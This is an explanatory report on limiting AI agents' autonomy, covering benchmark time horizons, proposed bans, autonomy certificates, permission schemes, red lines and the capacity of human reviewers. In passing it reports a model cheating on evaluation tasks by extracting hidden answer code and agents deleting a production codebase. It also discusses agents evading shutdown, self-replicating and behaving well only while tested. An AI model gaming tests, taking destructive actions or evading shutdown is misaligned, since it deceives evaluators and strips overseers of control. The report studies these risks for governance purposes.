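# Limits on the autonomy of AI agents, and whether regulators can set them when agents act and communicate with one another

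## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what can be limited?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans how to do a task, acts through software tools, observes the result, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers and process insurance claims. An ordinary chatbot can give its user a list of hotels, while an agent can also book a room and pay for it.

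Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to do without a person's approval. Positions range from banning fully autonomous agents to relying on existing law. Setting limits is harder when agents interact, because each agent's behaviour depends on the others and different organisations may be responsible for them.

### The loop and the parts of an agent

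Most of the agents now in commercial use run on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides such an agent into three parts. The model plans. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, turning its output into an action, such as a search or a payment, and feeding the outcome back to it as new input. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model tools, memory and access to other services.

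A model by itself only produces text. If that text requests a room booking, the harness either carries out the request or blocks it. Limits can therefore be placed on the model or in the harness. A developer can train or instruct the model not to request certain actions, which works as far as the model follows its training and instructions. A programmer can also write the harness to block those requests, whatever text the model produces.

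Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an agent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their work, takes a similar view in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It says that looking up information does not make a system an agent, but using that information to plan and complete a multi-step task does. Reid and colleagues confine their analysis to language models, whereas the DRCF also includes systems that use other kinds of algorithm, such as recommender systems. The difference would matter in a statute, because self-driving cars and chess engines also run this kind of loop. Reid and colleagues add that words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe patterns in what an agent does and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

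The loop lets an agent try again when something fails, but it also lets errors build up. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, quotes an industry leader who describes the negative impact as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. That is a rough approximation. If each of *n* steps independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 39% for 50 steps with a 1% error rate. An agent that notices its mistakes can repair some of them, but others cannot be undone. One executive told Mohanty about agents that had deleted an entire production codebase.

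### Autonomy, capability and authority

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent can decide on actions and carry them out without a person's approval. A highly autonomous agent completes a task on its own, while a less autonomous one often stops to ask for approval. Capability is what the agent could do, given its model's skill and the tools it can use. Authority is what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, has permitted it to do.

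Capability and autonomy vary separately. A highly capable coding agent has little autonomy if it must ask before changing any file, while a crude program that pays invoices overnight unsupervised has a lot.

Much of the trouble with limits comes from a gap between an agent's authority and its capability. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to spend no more than 500 euros and gives it a credit card with a limit of 5,000. The agent has the authority to spend only 500 euros but is capable of spending 5,000. A prepaid card with 500 euros on it would close the gap, because the agent could not overspend even if it misread the instruction.

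Authority can also be vague. One expert Mohanty interviewed gave the example of a user who tells an agent, "I want to throw a party". The agent can infer why the user wants a party and who should come, then send the invitations and buy the supplies. The user has approved the goal but none of these actions. Mohanty raises the possibility of a monetary limit on the supplies, which anyone can check without guessing what the user meant.

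### What a limit can act on

In an invented example, a traveller gives an agent a budget of 500 euros to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for three nights. A travel company built the agent on an AI developer's model and offers it to customers. The agent starts two helper agents, one to find a flight and one to compare hotels. The flight costs 190 euros, and the hotel's own agent quotes 340 euros for the room, which brings the total to 530. The traveller's agent observes that this is over budget and negotiates with the hotel's agent, which aims for a higher price on the hotel's behalf. They settle on 300 euros for the room, and the traveller's agent pays a total of 490.

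The arrangement resembles one the DRCF describes, in which a supervisor agent assigns the flight booking only after other agents have booked the accommodation. A limit could apply to at least six things in this arrangement.

| What the limit acts on | A possible limit in the travel example | Who can set it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The agent may search, negotiate and book, but may not take out credit | Developer, through training and defaults; deployer, through the tools it connects |
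| Approval steps | The agent must ask before any payment that the hotel will not refund | Deployer and user |
| Running time | The agent stops after two hours or 200 steps | Deployer |
| Money and computing power | The agent may spend 500 euros, and only a set amount of computing | User for the money; deployer for the computing |
| Delegation | The agent may start two helpers, which may not start others | Developer and deployer |
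| Agents it may contact | The agent may deal only with hotels registered on one booking platform | Deployer, or the platform |

The developer, which builds the model or agent, can affect every copy in use but does not know what each traveller wants. The deployer, here the travel company, controls the passwords and the payment system. The user knows the purpose and the budget but may lack the time or knowledge to adjust anything else. A regulator seldom sets these limits itself, but it can require developers and deployers to set them, keep records, or offer users certain controls. The DRCF, in a paper that it does not present as policy, calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must seek human approval. It also lists approval steps, spending limits and monitoring among the safety controls that often accompany more autonomous systems.

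Some of these limits are already routine. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, stops its test agents when they reach a set time or a set number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Delegation needs more care, because a cap on what the first agent may spend does not by itself limit what its helpers may spend. Reid and colleagues write that an agent should generally pass only a subset of its own authority to a new agent, and that someone has to govern the new agent for as long as it exists.

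A limit on contact between agents is hard to define because contact can be indirect. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. If a rule only stopped the traveller's agent from sending messages, the agent could still coordinate with others through a shared calendar.

### How long a task agents can complete alone

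The usual measure of how much work an agent can do without help is METR's "time horizon". METR first establishes how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

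METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human working time, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-hour limit on the travel agent's running time could still allow several hours' worth of human work. An agent is also not necessarily dependable on tasks below its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

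By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure. On 8 May 2026 METR made the most recent addition to its public list, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The next month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

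METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting bugs or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model had been told to solve the tasks within certain rules, so in these tests its capability exceeded its authority.

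*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next round of results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

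Agents succeed less often in real work than the benchmarks suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published success rates from its own research, the most recent measurement of what agents complete alone in daily work. Its agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

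Agents can manage only much shorter tasks when users need more reliability than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. It puts the best models' extrapolated 80% horizon for September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The comparison rests on an extrapolation and includes little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Even so, a gap of that size is a reason not to set a limit on unsupervised work from benchmark results alone.

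### Agents in use in mid-2026

Organisations give their agents much less freedom than the longest benchmark tasks might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and found two common patterns as of mid-2026.

Inside companies, agents help staff to write code, research a question or organise a calendar. A person or a program can check the output, so the company cares more about the result than about each step. Agents that face customers work under much tighter limits. They extract information from submitted documents or answer queries by following a handbook, and they decline to answer when they find no relevant source. Companies accept less flexible agents in exchange for control because a mistake with a customer can damage the company's reputation or break a financial rule.

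Reid and colleagues found little deliberate coordination between agents. The main exception is coding products, where one agent starts several workers and gives each a part of the job. Elsewhere, a "router" agent may pass a customer's query to a specialist agent, but it hands over the whole context, and often only one agent is active at a time. Different employees' agents can still interact by accident when they edit the same document or calendar.

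This picture comes from a small number of conversations; the report thanks ten people for advice on industry practice. The DRCF's paper of March 2026 broadly agrees with it, and places most deployments in the low to middle range of its autonomy scale. It also mentions that the insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food, which looks more like teamwork. Mohanty expects the balance to shift soon, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of agents interacting with people and with each other by the end of 2027.

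Consumers already have more freedom to use autonomous agents than companies allow themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source harness and scaffold that anyone can combine with a model, and Hermes, a similar system, pursue open-ended requests with a high degree of autonomy. An employee usually needs clearance from a risk or compliance department to use such an agent at work, while a private user can switch it on without asking anyone. Private users also do much of what a deployer would otherwise do, such as choosing the tools, holding the passwords and deciding when the agent must ask for approval, so there is no company to set several of the limits in the table that a company would normally set.

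Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents are beginning to appear as "users" of the services that companies run for their customers. The Lisbon booking is one example. The hotel may have confined its own agent to a narrow script, but it cannot set limits on the customer's agent when the two negotiate, and it may not know that it is dealing with an agent.

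## What limits on autonomy have been proposed?

A business such as a hotel cannot control how much autonomy a customer's agent has, but researchers, security agencies and legislators have proposed limits that would apply before the agent interacts with other agents. Some proposals would prohibit the most autonomous agents or the most capable AI systems. Others grade agents by how much they involve their users and attach duties to each grade. Security agencies have focused on the tasks and permissions an agent is given, while several US bills target specific behaviours, such as self-replication.

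### Prohibiting fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a ban in four steps. The researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They first rank AI systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom level, the program prints the model's text and nothing else depends on it. One level up, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer has written. Next, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the top level, the fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, whereas at every lower level a person has decided which functions exist.

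The second step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that risk grows as people give up control. They went through 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and asked how more autonomy affects each one. More autonomy can make work more efficient, but it can also leave people with many interconnected errors to find and fix. For privacy, safety and security, they concluded that the risk simply grows.

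Full autonomy also removes a safeguard. A developer who controls an agent's code can block the agent from communicating with third parties, but an agent that writes its own code may override the block or find a route the developer did not foresee.

Finally, Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks. Supporters say it could help explain human intelligence or offset human error. Some also expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities, would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should keep some control over it too. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations,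 and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

The steps are not equally strong. Anyone can check whether an agent writes and runs its own code. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim that risk grows with autonomy on a reading of research, product marketing and industry surveys, and they do not measure how fast the risk grows. The last step has at least two exceptions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that a user who cannot follow very complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. They also think that careful development may be justified in a closed environment, where an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. But they accept that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

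In the travel example, the agent searches, negotiates and pays through tools that the travel company connected. It is a multi-step agent, so the ban would not apply to it. But suppose one hotel's website offers no connection for agents, and the agent writes a ten-line program to read the prices off the page. It would then count as fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' ranking, even though its budget and task have not changed.

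Full autonomy is hard to define. Agents that write and run code are ordinary commercial products, yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the scales researchers have proposed, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. One scale it reproduces applies the term only to a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. A ban on fully autonomous agents could therefore cover nothing or a large part of the software industry, depending on the definition.

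In their text, though not in their ranking, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A statute could make a ban workable by using that condition. An agent could then write programs as long as they ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer whose boundaries the agent cannot change, and an inspector could examine the sandbox. But this would also turn the ban into a rule about permissions. Mitchell and colleagues do not name a body that would enforce a ban, and they call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits.

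Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made a different case for prohibition in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They were concerned about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If a developer trains such an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold, the agent has an incentive to stop them. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent capable enough to recognise a test can behave well until the test is over. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

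This prohibition would clearly not cover an agent that books three nights in Lisbon and then stops. An agent told by a hotel chain to maximise the chain's profits over the next ten years would be closer to being covered, provided that it planned much better than people can. "Sufficiently capable" is no easier to define than "fully autonomous". Still, the proposal has a practical advantage, because a regulator that controls computing power does not have to catch an agent misbehaving in a test.

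### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a much broader ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Congress has not passed it. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Act would permanently prohibit systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work and systems that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

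The bill would also prohibit systems that might lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the text lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which is enough for a ban. Two are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

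None of these five traits is autonomy. A system with any of them would be illegal even if it asked a person's permission before every step, while a simple program that pays invoices overnight has plenty of autonomy but none of the traits. The bill comes closest to regulating autonomy where it deals with control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published before the bill's text, proposed that a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

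That agency, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, would both set the limits and check them. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would pause work on advanced AI, which Stan describes as any system trained on 10^25 or more operations, until the department had its staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and Sanders and Casar speak of a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

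The threshold for the pause is relatively easy to check, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. The list of traits is harder to apply, because the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill forbids anyone to possess or deploy a system with any of these traits, so if the model behind the travel company's agent could automate AI research, the company could not use it even to compare hotels.

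Reason objects that the bill would outlaw the leading systems already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. The article also criticises the bill for punishing what a system could do rather than harm it has done, and for applying criminal penalties to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

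The sponsors may not regard the first point as an objection. They present today's abilities as a reason for the bill, and they propose to stop work on the most advanced systems anyway. But Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, so it matters how many products the traits cover. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, shares the sponsors' worries but does not support the ban (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with AI that builds better AI.

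### Grading agents by the role of the user

A scale of autonomy allows different rules at each level, whereas a ban sets a single limit. The idea of a scale is older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Carmakers and regulators now use a similar scale for self-driving vehicles.

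Feng and colleagues base their scale on what is left for the user to do. The user's role has five levels.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and the decisions, and calls on the agent for help | The traveller visits the booking sites, and the agent summarises hotel reviews |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares the work and can take over at any time | The traveller chooses a hotel while the agent looks for flights |
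| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no means of taking over | The agent plans the trip and asks whether price or location matters more |
| 4 | Approver | Approves certain actions and supplies missing information, such as a password | The agent arranges everything and asks before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | The agent books and pays, and the traveller finds out from the log |

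Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is the developer's choice and not simply a result of the model's ability. They describe one research agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request each time. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has.

Feng and colleagues propose turning their scale into a limit with an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government institute, a non-profit organisation such as METR or a private company could issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or send the agent back for changes. Other developers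 and other agents could read the certificate while the agent was in use.

To test an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", because ordinary benchmarks measure whether an agent succeeds but not how much help it asks for. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a tester approves or rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches the target. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

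The procedure does not fully separate autonomy from capability. Suppose a developer replaces the model in an AI travel agent with a better one and changes nothing else. If the new version needs less help to reach the target, it may move up a level, although nobody has decided to give it more freedom. To separate the two, the tester would also have to check whether the agent stops and waits when it is supposed to, even on tasks it could finish alone.

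Another difficulty is that Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. In the travel example, the main agent started the helper that compares hotels, so the main agent is the helper's user. The helper could have a level 3 certificate and consult its user at every stage without any person knowing. A regulator that wanted a person involved would have to say so and state which agent in the chain must consult that person.

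Feng and colleagues think certificates can also help developers of such systems choose agents that work well together. If every agent is at level 1, all of them wait for instructions, but agents that are all at level 5 may communicate so little that people find it hard to steer or audit the system.

The autonomy scale in the DRCF paper only describes agents on the market. A typical one might submit an expense claim under close supervision. Companies have no duty to keep their agents below any particular level.

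Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes shifting liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous, without prohibiting any level of autonomy. Interface, a European think tank, models the proposal on British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives while it is driving itself, and responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. A 2018 act protects users from civil claims. Interface would place agents on a five-level scale that takes into account how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside tools they can access. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2. Liability would begin to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers would bear most of it at level 5.

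This gives developers a financial reason to limit autonomy. A traveller who approved the wrong hotel on a clear payment screen would bear most of the loss. If the agent had chosen and paid for the hotel without asking, the travel company and the developer would bear more of the liability, so they might decide that a payment screen was worth the inconvenience. Nobody would check compliance in advance. A court or an insurer would determine the agent's level of autonomy after something had gone wrong, which is why Interface also recommends logs of agents' decisions and clear signs that an agent is acting.

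Interface acknowledges that the analogy with cars has limits. A car is a physical object with a narrow task, whereas an agent may book a hotel and then edit a contract. An agent can also pass work to other agents with different developers and users, while a car's occupant stays the same during a journey.

The most serious weakness of all these scales is that a level describes how someone uses a model. The same model can be a level 1 assistant in a word processor and a level 5 agent on a home computer, and a user may be able to switch between the two by changing a setting. A regulator that certified the model would learn little about either use. Feng and colleagues reply that a certificate should cover a particular agent, with its model, instructions and tools, in a particular environment. If any of these changed, the developer might have to renew the certificate, though the issuer could speed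 up renewal for minor changes.

That answer works best for a company that sells one stable product. If the travel company connected a new booking platform every week, it would need either a weekly review or a definition of "minor" broad enough to cover each new connection. The answer is least suited to open-source systems such as OpenClaw, because there may be no company to apply for a certificate.

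The existing scales also disagree with one another. In one that *Defining AI Agents* reproduces, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues put the collaborator at level 2 and make the user the consultant at level 3. A law that required safeguards "from level 3" would have to specify the scale. More importantly, a low level is not always much safer than a high one. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that can do so only after a user clicks to approve. A safety framework that tested both without a user would rate the second as safer, but in practice the risks are similar.

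### Limiting tasks and permissions

An organisation can limit what an agent is able to access, rather than assess how independent it is. Six cybersecurity agencies, two from the United States and one each from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, took this approach in their joint guidance of 1 May 2026, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The guidance covers both external threats to an agent and risks from the agent's own behaviour.

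The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman adds that the agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, starting with the lower-risk tasks. Another law firm, Reed Smith, notes that the guidance concentrates on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. The organisation has to decide what each agent in such a system may do, so a single list of permissions is not enough.

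Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it, and to define the points at which a person must approve an action. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to set the limits.

An organisation can write such limits as a "traffic light" scheme. The agent may carry out green tasks on its own, needs a person's consent for amber tasks, and may not attempt red ones. For the trip to Lisbon, the travel company might mark searching and negotiating as green, a non-refundable hotel payment as amber, and taking out credit as red. It would enforce the ban on credit most reliably by not connecting the agent to any lender.

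Permissions are easier to check than autonomy. An auditor can read the list of an agent's tools, passwords and accounts, then attempt a forbidden payment to see whether the harness blocks it. Neither step requires predicting what the model will decide. The colours are harder to audit, since someone has to judge whether a task has been given the right colour, and the organisation making that judgement usually benefits from being lenient.

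Strict permissions also make an agent less useful. On a strict reading of the six agencies' advice, the travel agent could search for hotels but should not book anything, because a booking involves a payment card and often a passport number. Mitchell and colleagues found that the same feature often produces both the benefit and the risk. For example, access to a bank account lets an agent buy things easily, but also lets it empty the account. They reported in early 2025 that technology companies had for that reason held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own.

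The cost of a limit depends on the action. Suppose that an agent gets an action wrong with probability *p*, that the mistake costs *L*, that a person asked for approval would notice it with probability *c*, and that asking costs *t* in time and delay. An approval step is then worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*.

The room in Lisbon costs 300 euros. If the agent books the wrong room 2% of the time and the traveller would notice half of these mistakes, asking saves an average of 3 euros per booking. That is probably worth a few seconds of the traveller's attention. If the hotel allows free cancellation, *L* falls almost to zero and the agent may as well book without asking. Asking before each of 40 searches would take far more time than it could save. The least certain value in the calculation is *c*, because users who approve many requests may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues call this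 "rubber stamping" and recommend level 4 agents for work that involves many small, low-stakes decisions.

The best reply to the complaint about usefulness follows from the same calculation. An organisation can often limit the harm from mistakes without taking tools away from the agent. It can choose refundable bookings, keep backups of files, or give the agent a prepaid card with 500 euros on it. The six agencies similarly tell organisations, in a passage quoted by the software company TinyFish, to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and ways of evaluating agents mature. They openly accept a loss of usefulness but present it as temporary.

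An action that the user can reverse may still harm other people. The travel agent could reserve rooms at ten hotels, let the traveller choose one on the last day and cancel the other nine for free. The traveller would lose nothing and the company would see no reason to forbid it, but nine hotels would be left with empty rooms. Deployers set permissions to protect themselves and their customers, and do not consider harm to others unless a contract or law makes them do so.

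### Red lines on behaviour

A red line is a prohibition that applies whatever the benefits. It may apply to every agent, regardless of its level of autonomy or permissions. Self-replication is a common candidate, since an agent that copies itself to computers outside its principal's control may keep running after the principal tries to stop it. Other candidates are evading shutdown and breaking into computers.

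The travel example shows why the wording matters. The main agent starts two helpers, which may well run on the same model, and a rule against "creating copies" would forbid this ordinary arrangement. A better rule would forbid an agent from copying its model or harness to a computer that its principal has not authorised, or from starting agents that continue after the task has ended. The travel agent also has a running time of two hours. If it used the traveller's calendar to schedule its own restart after that, it would have evaded a shutdown, even if it did so only to finish comparing hotels.

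A legislature can prohibit a behaviour or the ability to engage in it. If it prohibits the behaviour, a regulator can wait until an agent breaks the rule and then use the records to prove it. This is fairer to developers whose systems have done nothing wrong, and it answers the complaint in Reason about punishing a system for what it might do. But a penalty may come too late if an agent has already copied itself to computers that nobody can find. That is the best argument for prohibiting the ability itself, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does with its list of traits. However, prohibiting the ability also restricts systems that would never have misused it.

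Prohibiting an ability requires a test for it, and two other American bills show that legislators do not think the tests are ready. Both bills, as described, would pay for gathering the evidence that a prohibition needs, without imposing one. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill whose text is reproduced by Congress.wiki, would set up a federal testing programme and require the government to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan would have to summarise the test results on self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and other risks, and recommend standards and licensing requirements. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a House bill that would fund research into how to monitor AI systems for self-replication and self-preservation, and how to prevent both.

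Some behaviours are much easier to test for than others. A tester can give an agent access to a second computer and see whether a copy of the agent appears there. Sherman's bill also mentions "self-awareness" and "ambition", but no similar test would settle whether a system had either. If inspectors are meant to enforce a red line, it should specify an event they could find in a log.

Even a good test cannot prove that an agent will never do something. If an agent does not replicate itself in *n* independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without replication, the rate could still be almost 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 cases in a million bookings. The estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which Cohen and colleagues doubt for the most capable agents.

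Supporters of red lines can combine the prohibition with limits on what an agent can reach, rather than relying only on tests of its behaviour, so that an agent that tries to copy itself cannot. The travel company could keep the model's files on servers the agent cannot read and block connections to computers not on an approved list. An inspector could check both measures even if the agent had never tried to copy itself.

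## Do approval steps and written rules keep an agent within its limits?

A blocked connection or a prepaid card limits an agent without anyone watching. Many other limits depend on a person who approves the agent's actions or can step in, or on written instructions that tell the model what it may not do. Both are easy to add to an existing agent, but they work only if people read approval requests carefully and models follow the instructions.

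### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

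Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every action. In many cases, a person who watches and can intervene may be enough. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

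A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Or its intended purpose may fall within one of eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Ranking job applicants counts as employment, while booking a hotel in Lisbon falls outside all eight areas. An employer could not avoid the rules by having a person sign off each ranking, because the rules require human oversight of high-risk systems, and providing it does not change their classification.

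General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on how the provider describes its product. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An assistant that books hotels and sorts job applications could therefore fall under Article 14.

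The article does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the amended dates on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn overseers about automation bias in a manual, but the deployer decides how many requests each overseer handles.

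### How many requests a person can review

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each of which takes 40 consequential actions an hour, and wants a person to approve every one. The agents produce 2,000 requests an hour. If each takes 30 seconds to review, the total is

50 × 40 × 30 = 60,000 seconds,

or about 17 hours of review for every hour of operation. The company would need 17 people working without a break, each of whom could keep up with three agents. A single reviewer would have 1.8 seconds per request. Thirty seconds is probably enough to check the price and dates of a hotel room, but not to check a long change to a computer program.

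Reid and colleagues include oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the safety concerns about groups of agents. A company might respond by employing fewer reviewers and accepting that they will sometimes be inattentive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the consequences with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A language model scored the risk of the less clear-cut actions and fixed rules scored the rest. Every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

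*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, until it catches only one dangerous action in five. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, sending all the actions let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy, which sent 72% of actions for review, let 22% through.

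Turan did not fit the fatigue curve to real people, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan also chose difficult actions, which raises the percentages. The simulation does explain how extra approval steps can make an agent less safe, because requests about harmless actions use up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones. If reviewers do tire, then in the test *p* × *c* × *L* > *t* for whether an approval step is worthwhile, *c*, the chance that a person notices a mistake, falls as the agent asks more often.

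### What users do when an agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on real users from millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with customers' own agents that run on its models. Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

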